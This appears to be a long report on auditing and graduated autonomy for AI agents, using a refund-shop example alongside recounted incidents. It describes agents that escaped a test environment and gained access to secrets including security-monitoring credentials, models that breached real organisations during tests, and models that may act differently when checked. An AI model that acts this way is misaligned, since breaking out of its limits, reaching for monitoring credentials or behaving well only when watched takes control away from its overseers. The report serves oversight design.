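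No person approved the agents' actions, and audit had largely failed as well. The staff who handled the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May, so nobody with the authority to act had all the information. The outside review also left out the early warnings. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to examine only 7 to 13 July.

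People were also losing control of the limits on the agents. The agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems, and Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If they had used this access to switch off the monitoring, OpenAI might have lost its last way to notice them. For a few days the agents came close to governing themselves, but OpenAI was still able to stop the tests and did so.

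### Breaches that came to light late

Other developers have had similar failures in tests. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing before release. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

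People had set up those tests incorrectly, so the boundary between the tests and the outside world did not work as intended. People still controlled the limits, but nobody approved the individual actions. The public learned of the breaches about three months after the earliest test. An audit comparing the systems the agents contacted with their intended targets could have revealed the fault sooner.

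OpenAI reported another late discovery on 10 September. Its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June, but the company did not learn of it until August, more than six weeks later. The audit came too late to stop the access, whatever the limits were. At the shop, a 44-day delay would raise the exposure from $70,000 to $440,000.

People sometimes know what an agent has done, but the information goes no further. Nolan (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. Their knowledge counted as an audit only if someone who could impose consequences also had it.

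### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Seventeen months before the intrusion, four researchers at Hugging Face had argued that some agents should not exist at all. The argument of Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rests on five premises:

1. **Autonomy comes in degrees, and each degree gives the system more control.** At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses between parts of the program, then which tool to use and with what values, and then whether to continue. At the top, it writes new code and runs it.
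2. **Risks to people grow as they give up control.** Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For privacy, safety and security, they concluded that more autonomy increases the risk. For others, such as efficiency, both the benefits and the risks can grow.
3. **The top level removes a protection.** At the lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block contact with outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code could create breaches that they did not foresee, and might override human control.
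4. **Full autonomy brings no clear benefit to justify this.** Agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.
5. **Human checks have prevented disasters.** In 1980 US warning computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the false alarm by comparing separate warning systems.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They argue that people should also keep some control over a very capable general AI, which some hope could help with problems such as climate change and hunger.

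The second premise draws on product descriptions, industry surveys, news reports and earlier research, not on measured rates of harm at each level. It is plausible if an agent's surroundings stay the same, but a deployer can also change them. For example, an agent that writes code in an isolated test environment may endanger fewer people than a simpler agent that can pay out money without a cap.

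The conclusion also depends on what "fully autonomous" means. In their introduction, Mitchell and colleagues apply the term to systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", which would include only agents that can exceed their limits. Their table of levels applies it to any agent that creates and runs new code, which would include an ordinary coding agent even if its user approved every command. Neither definition depends on whether anyone audits the agent, so neither matches self-governing operation.

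The fifth premise is weaker for agents than for missile warnings. Mitchell and Ghosh, two of the four, returned to the subject a year later with Samir Passi in the paper on how oversight degrades the overseer. Mitchell and colleagues still want people to assess agents while they run, because no test before release can cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, but they no longer think having a person present is enough. The officers who recognised the false alarm in 1980 had separate instruments to compare, while a person supervising an agent often sees only what the agent's software presents.

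### The case for unattended operation within limits

The case for unattended operation starts with evidence that people who approve requests all day catch few of the bad ones, so removing many of those approvals may reduce safety only slightly. Approval is also too slow at scale. At a minute each, one person would need more than 280 hours to approve the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log. Unattended agents can still be controlled, because software can apply limits as fast as an agent acts, and people can use the time they save to choose the limits and audit the results.

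Khan and Kumar propose a version of this for software, which they call "unattended delivery". The agent would release code to users within a policy that a person sets, and a person would review the audit. Before allowing this, an organisation would need:

- a signed record of where each piece of code came from
- a log that it can replay
- independent evidence that finished tasks really work
- automatic withdrawal of the permission if performance falls

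Their own measurements suggest that current agents are far from ready. For the level just below unattended delivery, they propose that checks should back at least 95% of an agent's claims to have finished something. In their sessions, the figure was 42.2%. A deployer could reasonably accept a threshold below 95% where mistakes are easy to reverse.

### Testing both arguments on the cases

The intrusion into Hugging Face strongly supports Mitchell and colleagues' third premise. Agents that wrote and ran their own code broke out of an environment that OpenAI had built and tested to contain them. The long-horizon model did the same on a smaller scale, in about an hour.

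The case also shows how hard the recommendation would be to follow. OpenAI had not intended to build agents that exceeded their limits, and under the narrow definition the agents became fully autonomous only when they got out. Developers cannot reliably predict which agents will get out. They could stop all agents from running code, but that would also eliminate useful coding agents that stay within their limits.

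The case for unattended operation depends on the agent's limits holding. A cap on refunds holds easily if the agent can only look up orders and request payments. It is less secure if the agent can run code and has learned to search for security flaws. The exposure calculation gives the largest possible loss only while the cap works, so a deployer of the more capable agent also has to consider how quickly someone would discover that the cap had failed.

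More human approval might not have prevented the intrusion. People saw warnings in May, June and July, but the tests continued. OpenAI's pause of the long-horizon model went better because few people had access, monitoring was running, and staff treated the failures as a reason to stop. Neither outcome depended on a person approving each action. However, the pause is a single success, reported by the company itself, in a deployment too small to reveal rare failures.

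The tests at OpenAI and Anthropic do not show how often deployed agents would break out. OpenAI's agents had reduced safeguards and were trying to solve hacking problems, so ordinary agents should cause such incidents less often. But most deployers have far fewer security staff than a large AI developer, so they might take longer to notice if one of their agents did break out.

The shop can still let its refund agent run on a Sunday, because the agent cannot write or run code and cannot change its cap. Before letting the agent write and run its own scripts, the shop would need an isolated place to run them, a monitor that stops the agent whenever there is doubt, and someone on call with the authority to keep it stopped.

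## How must an audit be designed to find what went wrong?

Several of the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic left traces that nobody with authority examined in time. An auditor looks for such traces but usually lacks the time to read everything.

Suppose that after some months the shop lets its agent settle all 2,000 refund requests a day, each for $50 or less. Employees no longer approve payments, so the finance manager's weekly audit becomes the main human check. If every refund went wrong, the shop could lose up to $700,000 before her next audit.

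### What the auditor examines

The manager has to examine the agent's actions, the limits in force when it acted, any changes to those limits, and the performance of whoever reviewed the actions.

To check the agent's actions, the auditor should start from the list of requests, because a list of payments would leave out every honest customer the agent refused. She should also compare the agent's log with the payment system's record. Logs can also lose their early parts. In the coding sessions that Khan and Kumar studied, a tool that replayed only the most recent 2 MiB of a log would have missed 48.1% of the data.

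A useful log contains the agent's inputs, each tool call with the values passed to it, and the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) also calls for logging the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. That reasoning helps an auditor understand a decision but is weak evidence, because models' written reasoning does not always match how they reached an answer.

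An audit needs a dated record of each change to the agent's limits, with the name of the person who made it. Without that record, if an engineer raised the refund limit to $500 on Wednesday for a test and restored it on Friday, an auditor checking the settings on Monday would not see that the limit had been higher for two days. The record should also cover changes to the agent's tools, its model and any automated reviewer.

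To assess reviewers, the manager samples what they allowed and what they refused. She can also ask them to explain their decisions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for companies that use AI to build AI. Auditors would choose a piece of research, and the people responsible would have to explain it at short notice, without AI help, and show that they understood it when they accepted it. If they failed, the company would pause every release that depends on the work but would not discipline anyone.

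Expecting an audit may also make reviewers more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

### The chance of finding a fault

The agent now settles 14,000 requests a week. Suppose 0.5% of them, or 70, are wrong, and the manager checks 10% at random. Each wrong refund enters her sample with probability *s* = 0.1. Once it is there, she recognises the fault with probability *c*, her catch rate. She therefore finds any particular fault with probability *s·c* and misses it with probability 1 − *s·c*. If her misses are independent, she misses all *k* faults with probability (1 − *s·c*)^k, which gives:

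P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − s·c)^k

| Assumed catch rate | Chance of finding one particular fault | Faults found in an average week | Chance of finding at least one of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1.4% | 1 | 63% |
| 90% | 9% | 6 | Over 99% |

Both catch rates are assumptions, close to the rates at which people and a classifier caught dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. That experiment tested live approval, whereas an auditor has more time and can see the outcome, such as whether the kettle came back.

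Random sampling usually catches common faults but often misses rare ones. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, calculate that a 10% sample includes at least one of 50 bad items more than 99% of the time, but a single bad item only 10% of the time. If the agent emailed the customer list to a stranger once, a 10% sample would probably miss that email. The manager should therefore check every action that could do serious harm on its own and sample the rest.

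The independence assumption can fail badly. A catch rate of 14% could mean that the auditor spots one in seven faults of every kind, or that she spots every duplicate claim and no doctored photos. In the second case, if all 70 faults involved doctored photos, she would find none of them, however many claims she checked.

Tests of AI auditors on program code suggest that such blind spots are real. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI auditor read the same material repeatedly and missed 57 of 110 faults every time. Further readings by six model families, some with a slightly amended rulebook, reduced the number of missed faults to 32. The paper attributes most of the misses to specifications that did not define the correct result, but notes that the raters who judged this were not independent. The shop can avoid some of these misses by writing down, before the audit,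 whether a scratched kettle counts as damaged.

### What the checking costs

Checking the 10% sample at five minutes a refund takes about 117 hours a week, the work of three full-time employees. At $30 an hour, that costs about $3,500, which is also the most the shop could lose on 70 wrong refunds. Finding those 70 would at most cover the cost of the audit, so the main reason to pay for it is to learn early about faults that could grow.

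The manager can reduce the cost more by improving the checks than by doing fewer of them. The next table gives the sample size she needs for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 70 faults.

| Catch rate | Refunds to check each week | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 4,189 | 349 |
| 80% | 733 | 61 |
| 90% | 652 | 54 |

Approving all 14,000 requests at one minute each would take 233 hours. A careless audit can therefore cost more than approving everything.

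*Learning-Driven Adaptive Audit Scheduling* (2026), which concerns audits of stored data, describes a trade-off in timing. Faults accumulate while the auditor waits, so a later audit is more likely to find one, but the undetected harm also grows. If a fault at the shop occurs at a steady rate, seven daily samples of 200 refunds are as likely to find it as one weekly sample of 1,400, and they may find it days sooner. Weekly audits make sense mainly if each audit takes a lot of preparation.

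### Random or risk-weighted samples

The manager may have some idea where the faults are. Suppose 10% of the refunds carry a warning sign, such as a new account or a repeated address, and 42 of the 70 faults are among them. If she uses more of her 1,400 checks on those refunds, she is more likely to find faults, but only if the signs are right. The table assumes a catch rate of 14%.

| How she divides 1,400 checks | Chance of finding a fault if 42 of the 70 carry a warning sign | Chance if none do |
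|---|---|---|
| All at random | 63% | 63% |
| Half on refunds with a sign, half on the rest | 96% | 42% |
| 80% on refunds with a sign, 20% on the rest | 99% | 20% |

A fraudster who learns the warning signs can avoid them, so part of the sample should stay random. The random part also gives the manager a fair estimate of the overall fault rate, which she can compare from month to month. A sample of only suspicious refunds would overstate that rate.

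Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar compromise, in which auditors get a fixed number of audits per period and wide discretion over what to audit, but some audits are chosen at random or spread evenly across departments. A 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 random audits if a quarter of all work would fail an audit, but 90 if only 5% would, in which case auditors would have to rely more on warning signs.

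### Measuring the auditor with planted cases

The formula is of little use unless the shop knows *c*, which it can measure by planting test cases. A colleague prepares 50 refund records with known faults, such as a photo that shows a different kettle, and mixes them into the manager's sample. The shop pays no money on these records, and the colleague keeps a sealed list of them so they can be removed from the accounts afterward.

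If she catches 40 of the 50, her catch rate is about 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The colleague should also break the result down by type. An auditor who caught all 25 duplicate claims but only 15 of 25 doctored photos would have the same 80% average despite a serious weakness in spotting the photos.

If the planted faults are more obvious than real ones, the manager's measured catch rate will be too high. The best ones to plant are probably copies of faults that the shop discovered by other means, such as customer complaints, though these leave out any kind of fault that nobody has noticed. Fifty planted faults add about four hours to each audit.

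A related test covers the whole oversight system. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and others for "oversight red-teaming", in which an organisation directs an AI system to sabotage the organisation's work and checks whether its usual oversight detects this. The shop could tell a copy of its agent, in a test environment, to pay false claims and hide them.

The planted set also needs some unusual but correct refunds, because an auditor who flags everything would catch every fault. If the manager wrongly flags 2% of correct refunds, her weekly sample of about 1,393 correct refunds and 7 wrong ones would produce about 28 false flags and 6 true ones. Someone has to recheck each flag before the shop accuses a customer or blames the agent.

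Rerunning the agent cannot replace this work. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports that an agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, a single rerun would show no damage seven times out of eight, and eight reruns would all show no damage about a third of the time.

### What the auditor reports

Once the manager knows her catch rate, she can estimate the week's total number of wrong refunds, including those she did not check. If she finds 3 with *s* = 10% and *c* = 80%, her estimate is 3 ÷ 0.08, or about 38. Because she found so few, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 110, even before she allows for uncertainty in the catch rate.

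An audit that finds no faults can rule out only larger numbers of them. If there had been 36 or more wrong refunds, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. With a catch rate of 14%, the same result would rule out only 213 or more. Readers therefore learn very little from a report of "no faults found" unless it includes the catch rate.

Her report should also include:

- how many requests there were and how she chose the sample
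- how many planted faults she caught, by type, and how many correct refunds she wrongly flagged
- any records that she could not obtain
- the limits in force, every change to them and who made it
- what she did not examine

An audit should count missing records as faults. Otherwise, anyone could hide a fault by discarding the record of it. Karamuk and colleagues apply this rule and point out that financial audit standards do the same.

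### How independent is the auditor?

The finance manager works for the company whose agent she is auditing. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
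| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but with a different model version | The operator or provider who holds the log |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the deployer pays | At most a cloud service; the model family, vendor and tools differ | The provider, but only before an outside witness receives the record |
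| 3 | An outside body, such as a regulator or insurer, that appoints and pays the auditor | No trained model in common, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the record |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit by a regulator-appointed auditor would still get 0 if she relied on the agent's own summary. If a vendor will not disclose which model its agent uses, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1.

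Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol has seven steps. The auditor:

1. lists the agent's tools and permissions
2. maps who pays, hosts and instructs each party
3. records which models and software each side uses
4. grades the evidence
5. tests the agent's behaviour
6. has a named person decide and sign the opinion
7. publishes the three grades with the opinion

The finance manager scores 1 for control and, when she checks a refund herself, 3 for shared components. If the shop's staff can edit the log, she scores 1 for evidence, which makes the audit grade 1 overall. She also loses her separate source of data when another of the shop's agents writes the returned-goods record, as in the example of the misread photo. Comparing refunds with that record repeats the agent's mistake, so she would have to count the kettles on the shelf instead.

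### Why a shared model family weakens an audit

Suppose an agent and an AI auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 1%. If they always miss the same faults, both miss 10% and the auditor adds nothing. In between, with equal miss rates *p* and a correlation ρ between the misses:

P(both miss) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

Adding auditors helps less when they tend to miss the same faults. By a standard formula, *n* auditors whose misses have correlation ρ are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, the agent and one auditor would both miss about 5% of faults. Using another company's model as the auditor therefore helps but leaves a lot of overlap in what they miss. The models in that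 test were judging other models' answers, so the result may not carry over to audits.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also model complete audits. An internal team that used a second agent from the same model family and read the provider's logs would find and report 5.9% of the faults visible in those logs. It would find none of the faults that can be detected only with tamper-evident records, such as an operator rewriting the log. An outside firm with tamper-evident records but the same model family would find and report 8.9% of the hardest type of fault. An in-house team with a different model family, fixed rules and stronger evidence would find and report 51.6%.

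These models' inputs were all assumed rather than measured, and other plausible assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7% instead of 5.9%. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors find on their own, so it cannot predict how well the shop's manager would do. The calculation is still a reason to switch the AI auditor to a different model before paying for an outside firm that would use the current one.

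### Evidence that nobody can quietly change

A log is weak evidence if the people or programs under audit can edit it. One remedy is to link the records, as Khan and Kumar's prototype does. It stores a fingerprint with each record, computed from that record and the previous fingerprint. If somebody alters a record, the fingerprints after it no longer match. The linked log took up 20% as much space as the raw logs and held no passwords or message contents.

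Someone who controls the whole log could still alter an entry and recompute every fingerprint after it. To guard against this, the shop could send the latest fingerprint to its outside accountant each evening. The log would then have to match the accountant's copies, which brings the evidence close to Ghanem and Al-Bander's grade 2.

An intact record may still be incomplete. A company that applied Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol to its own records of 3,413 web addresses had to set aside 82, because the fingerprints correctly matched what its software had read, but the software might have read only part of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the reading finished, what it covered and what it left out.

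The audited party can also cheat by choosing the sample. To prevent this, Karamuk and colleagues propose that the party first submit a fingerprint of every item to several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public source of random numbers that no party controls determines which items the party must reveal. The party can then no longer swap an item or influence the selection.

The audited party might still register the same data several times and show only the most favorable draw. With 10 bad items among 1,000 and a 10% sample, a single draw would miss all the bad items 35% of the time, but at least one of five draws would miss them all 88% of the time. The procedure therefore allows only one registration, under a name agreed in advance. This cannot prove that the party listed everything, so the shop's auditor would still compare the list with the bank's total.

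The shop hardly needs this procedure for a routine internal audit. The manager can save a copy of the week's log and then draw random numbers in front of a colleague. The full procedure is more useful when an outside software company runs the agent and would lose business if the audit went badly.

Such a company may also weigh the risk of getting caught. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that, with a 10% sample, hiding one fault is no longer worthwhile when the penalty is at least nine times the gain, assuming the auditor recognises every fault in the sample. If the auditor recognised only 14% of those faults, the penalty would have to be about 70 times the gain.

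### AI auditors under human ones

An AI auditor can read all 14,000 refunds instead of a sample, which helps most with rare faults. If only one refund is faulty, an AI auditor that catches half of all faults has a 50% chance of finding it, while a person who catches 90% of the faults they see but reads only a 10% sample has a 9% chance.

People still have to examine what it flags. If it catches 35 of the 70 faults and wrongly flags 2% of the correct refunds, the manager gets about 315 flags a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes her 26 hours, compared with 117 for the 10% sample.

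She also needs to know what the AI auditor misses. Checking 200 of the refunds it cleared would take her another 17 hours, and the sample would contain at least one of the 35 remaining faults only about 40% of the time. Planted cases give her a faster way to measure the AI auditor, as they do for her own work.

Companies already divide audit work in this way. Bengio and colleagues describe Petri, an Anthropic tool in which an auditor agent puts another model through realistic tasks. Other models then score the transcripts and pass the most worrying ones to people. The UK AI Security Institute has used Petri in its own testing. Bengio and colleagues also say that verifying oversight that people have handed to AI systems is a research priority, because the people in charge may not understand how it works.

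Automatic detectors can give unstable labels or miss some behaviour. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that repeating identical runs changed whether the answer was correct for 8% of one model's questions, so the rate from a single run can mislead. The paper's tool lets a person override any label and keeps the original, so an auditor can count how often people disagree with the detector.

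The final judgment should stay with a person. Ghanem and Al-Bander let AI systems gather evidence at any grade but require the opinion to be signed by a named human with the authority to withhold it. Bodkin and colleagues allow auditors to use AI while preparing, as long as the auditors understand the work well enough to question its makers themselves. A manager who signs whatever the AI auditor produces will catch only the problems it catches.

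### A budget that expires

An audit that is only a calendar entry is easy to postpone, because the agent keeps its cap whether or not anyone does the audit. The shop can fix this by giving the cap an expiry date and renewing it only after an audit.

The gateway would hold a rule such as "2,000 refunds a day until midnight on Monday". A completed audit extends the date by a week. If nobody completes one, the cap automatically falls to the original 200 a day. A missed audit then adds $10,000 a day to the possible loss instead of $100,000. The audit is mandatory in effect, whatever the law requires, because the agent cannot keep its full budget without one.

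If an audit meeting does not take place in time, Bodkin and colleagues would put the work on hold until it does, under the same restrictions that follow a failed audit. An appeal would not lift the restrictions.

The rule works only if the shop controls who can renew the cap and on what terms. Neither the agent nor the refund department should be able to change the cap's expiry date. The gateway should accept a renewal only if the manager has checked the full sample, counted missing records as faults and caught a minimum share of the planted cases. Without the last condition, the manager could keep the agent running by signing without checking anything.

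To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 70 faults, with a catch rate of 90%, the shop needs to spend 54 hours a week on checking for the renewal, plus 4 hours on planted cases. That is about a quarter of the time it would take to approve every refund.

The strongest objection is that an expired budget stops useful work for a reason unrelated to the agent's conduct. If the manager falls ill and the budget expires, 1,800 requests a day go back to the staff, who can handle only 1,200, so the queue grows by 600 a day. Staff who suddenly face 1,200 requests a day may also catch few bad ones, so the fallback might protect the shop less than it appears to.

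The shop can reduce these problems. It can train a second auditor, send a warning three days before the deadline, and accept a smaller audit in exchange for a shorter renewal. It can choose a better fallback, in which the agent still pays claims under $10 and prepares the rest for staff. Where stopping would be dangerous, as with an agent that maintains a hospital's network, the budget should shrink to cover only the tasks that keep the service running.

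Companies that produce software with agents may find it harder to limit the time they spend on audits. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as its model writes it. To prevent this, Bodkin and colleagues limit the number of audits and the time each department spends on them, and suggest a maximum of about ninety minutes per meeting. A deployer that cannot spare that much time can still give its agent a smaller autonomy budget, which needs less checking.

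## When should an agent's budget grow or shrink?

Audits can give a deployer reason to change an agent's budget as well as renew it. Graduated autonomy means widening or narrowing that budget in steps, according to evidence about the agent's conduct. The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends this approach in its human-oversight principle because people cannot approve every action in a long task. Bengio and colleagues write that deployers can relax approval requirements if agents prove reliable, so that wider autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They do not specify how much good conduct is enough, and they conclude that governance lags behind the way organisations already grant and adjust autonomy.

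### The parts of a graduated scheme

A graduated scheme needs a starting level, a record of evidence, a threshold for promotion and triggers for demotion. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design with all four. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells the services the design uses and reports no measurements of how well it works.

Every new agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in testing. Software scores the agent's last 50 actions from 0 to 100, and the score determines its tier.

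| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list information |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with audit afterwards only |

The score is a weighted average of accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. An average can hide a serious weakness. Safety counts for 20%, so an agent that scored 70 on safety and 100 on everything else would average 94, enough to stay in the top tier. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety, and an agent that falls below it moves down at once.

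Promotion is slower because the score must stay above a threshold for a whole window of 50 actions. The threshold is five points above the bottom of the new tier, so an agent needs 76 to become "trusted" but keeps that status until it drops to 71. Without this gap, an agent scoring about 71 would keep moving between tiers.

The evidence for changing an agent's budget comes from automatic scoring, planted test cases and the people who approve the agent's actions. If those people reject 30% of its proposals, its safety score cannot exceed 70. But an approver who accepts everything never triggers this limit. In the top tier, where the agent has the most freedom, nobody approves its actions, so there is no evidence from approvers.

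AWS gives one tier to the whole agent. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) instead attaches a level to each skill, so a sales agent might assess potential customers alone but only draft contract terms for a person. Refunds above a set amount always need a person, and no AI agent can edit the levels. Separate levels suit the shop because a good record on $50 refunds is little evidence that its agent can answer angry customers well. The drawback is that each skill has to build its own record.

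*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) also uses a level for each skill. Demotion is automatic, but promotion requires a person's recorded authorisation and a low correction rate, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The rate must also be lower than it was three review periods earlier. Taken literally, this rule would prevent the promotion of an agent that never needed a correction, so a deployer would have to make an exception for it.

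The thresholds in such schemes are mostly the designers' choices. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a six-level scheme and acknowledges that its weights and thresholds were not calibrated against data. A deployer can instead start from the fault rate it will tolerate and work out how much evidence would support that rate.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a share *p* of an agent's actions are wrong, and an auditor who recognises every fault checks *n* of them at random. The chance that she finds nothing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the fault rate is the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

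(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the auditor catches only a share *c* of the faults she sees, each check reveals a fault with probability *p·c*, and the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3/(n·c)

The bound is the highest fault rate that the clean record fails to rule out. The true rate may be much lower.

Before the shop let its agent settle all 2,000 daily requests, the agent settled 200 a day. The finance manager had checked 300 of its refunds and found no faults. The next table gives the highest fault rate the shop should plan for, and what that rate would mean at 2,000 refunds a day.

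| Manager's catch rate | Upper bound on the fault rate | Wrong refunds a day | Loss a day at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 20 | $1,000 |
| 80% | 1.25% | 25 | $1,250 |
| 14% | About 7% | About 140 | About $7,000 |

The promotion would save staff 1,800 approvals a day, or 30 hours of work, which costs $900 at $30 an hour. With a perfect auditor, the 1,800 extra refunds would add at most 18 wrong ones a day, which also cost $900. The shop could therefore expect to break even at worst, even if its staff would have stopped all 18. With a catch rate of 14%, the rate from Anthropic's approval experiment, the added loss could reach $6,300 a day. The shop therefore needs to measure the manager's own catch rate on planted cases before it relies on any of these bounds.

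The clean record is also weak evidence about the worst case. The move would raise the exposure from $10,000 to $100,000 for each day between audits. A shop that can bear a loss of only $70,000 would have to audit daily and either stop at 1,400 refunds a day or lower the limit on each refund to $35. The shop could also raise the budget in steps, first to 500 refunds a day and then to 1,000, and audit a new sample at each step. If the record turned out to be misleading, the shop would find out while the agent still had a smaller budget.

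### How a promotion rule can mislead

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use the same calculation to criticise the common rule of promoting an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten clean approvals cannot rule out a fault rate of 25.9%. It takes 59 to rule out a rate of 5%, 149 to rule out 2%, and 598 to rule out 0.5%. Even AWS's window of 50 actions, if all are clean, cannot rule out a rate of nearly 6%. Taneja and Weber work at Pheo, which makes software for controlling agents' actions, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

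Their own rule counts consecutive clean approvals and returns to zero after each rejection, so a bad agent can keep trying until it gets lucky. The formula does not show this. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time would reach 59 clean approvals in a row after about 5,000 requests on average, even if the approvers caught every fault. At the 1,800 requests a day that the shop's staff handle, that would take under three days.

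The shop can avoid this by fixing the sample size beforehand and counting every fault in the sample. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which concerns audits of software that detects AI-written text, also says that an auditor who uses the results to decide when to stop needs a different statistical procedure. The plan can still allow for a few faults. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of systems trained by trial and error, gives the number of runs needed to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence as 45 with no failure, 77 with one and 105 with two. The deployer would choose one of these plans before starting.

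Testing many skills creates a similar problem. If a deployer tested 100 skills that were all slightly too unreliable for promotion, about five would pass by chance.

The bound also assumes that faults are independent. If all 300 refunds came from one product and one kind of complaint, they would count as far fewer than 300 independent checks. Taneja and Weber treat their numbers as minimums for this reason.

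They also concede that a record of approved actions partly reflects the approvers' judgment. If the shop's staff refuse the agent's bad recommendations, the refunds they approve will show few faults. Once the agent is promoted, staff no longer screen its refunds, so the fault rate could rise even though the agent has not changed.

### Rare harms and unfamiliar tasks

Suppose the agent emails the customer list to a stranger once in every 1,000 tasks. An auditor who checked 300 tasks would find no violations 74% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 requires 2,995 clean checks, and showing that it is below one in a million requires about three million. At 2,000 refunds a day, the shop would need about four years to check three million, even if someone checked every refund.

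No realistic track record can justify letting an agent take an action unattended if that action could do unbearable harm once. A reset would not help, because the next record would be just as short. Taneja and Weber never promote 13 of their 33 action types, including destructive commands and access to login credentials.

A deployer can learn more from each run by deliberately causing problems than by waiting for them to occur. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, replays the same faults against different designs and records whether the agent does damage. It still needs a few hundred runs of each design to show that damage occurs less than 1% of the time. Such tests also don't measure how often problems will arise in real use.

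The record may also be unrepresentative, because the 200 refunds the agent settles alone may be simpler than the 1,800 it would take over. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) states that any such extension assumes failures are no more likely in real use than in the audited conditions, an assumption the audit does not test.

A better sample would come from the work the agent would do after promotion. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses this approach to test rules for releasing AI answers without human review, with experts evaluating the answers each rule would release. The shop can do the same at little risk, because its agent already writes recommendations for all 2,000 requests. The manager could draw 300 of the requests that the larger cap would cover and compare each recommendation with the returned goods before looking at what the staff decided. Bad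 recommendations would then count against the agent even if an employee had stopped them.

When an agent takes on an unfamiliar task, it can keep its budget for the kinds of refunds it has already handled. The new task starts at the lowest budget level, with a separate record.

### When to start again

A new model version calls for a budget reset, because the old record describes a different system and the new version may fail on requests that the old one handled well. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that after a relevant change to its model, instructions, tools, memory or surrounding software, an agent should not keep its authority merely because its name and credentials are the same.

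Developers update models often, so a shop that returned to 200 refunds a day after every update might spend much of its time raising the limit again. It can shorten that time by keeping the old version in use while the new one only makes recommendations. The manager would check 300 recommendations before switching versions, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. This works only if the vendor lets the shop choose when to update.

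Smaller changes can have a lighter procedure. AWS runs tests, including hostile ones, whenever someone changes the agent's instructions, configuration or tools. A single unauthorised tool call in a hostile test blocks the release. Khan and Kumar would withdraw autonomy automatically based on replayed tests and real use, for instance when a model upgrade leaves more of the agent's work unverified. Both approaches rely on tests that resemble the work, so a deployer should still reset the budget when the model changes.

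The hardest problem is an agent that behaves differently when someone checks it, because the formula holds only if checked and unchecked actions are alike. If the agent is careful only when it expects a check, the bound will be wrong however large *n* grows. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, warn that advanced systems are increasingly able to detect tests and adjust their behaviour. Bengio and colleagues list tests that still work on such models among their research priorities.

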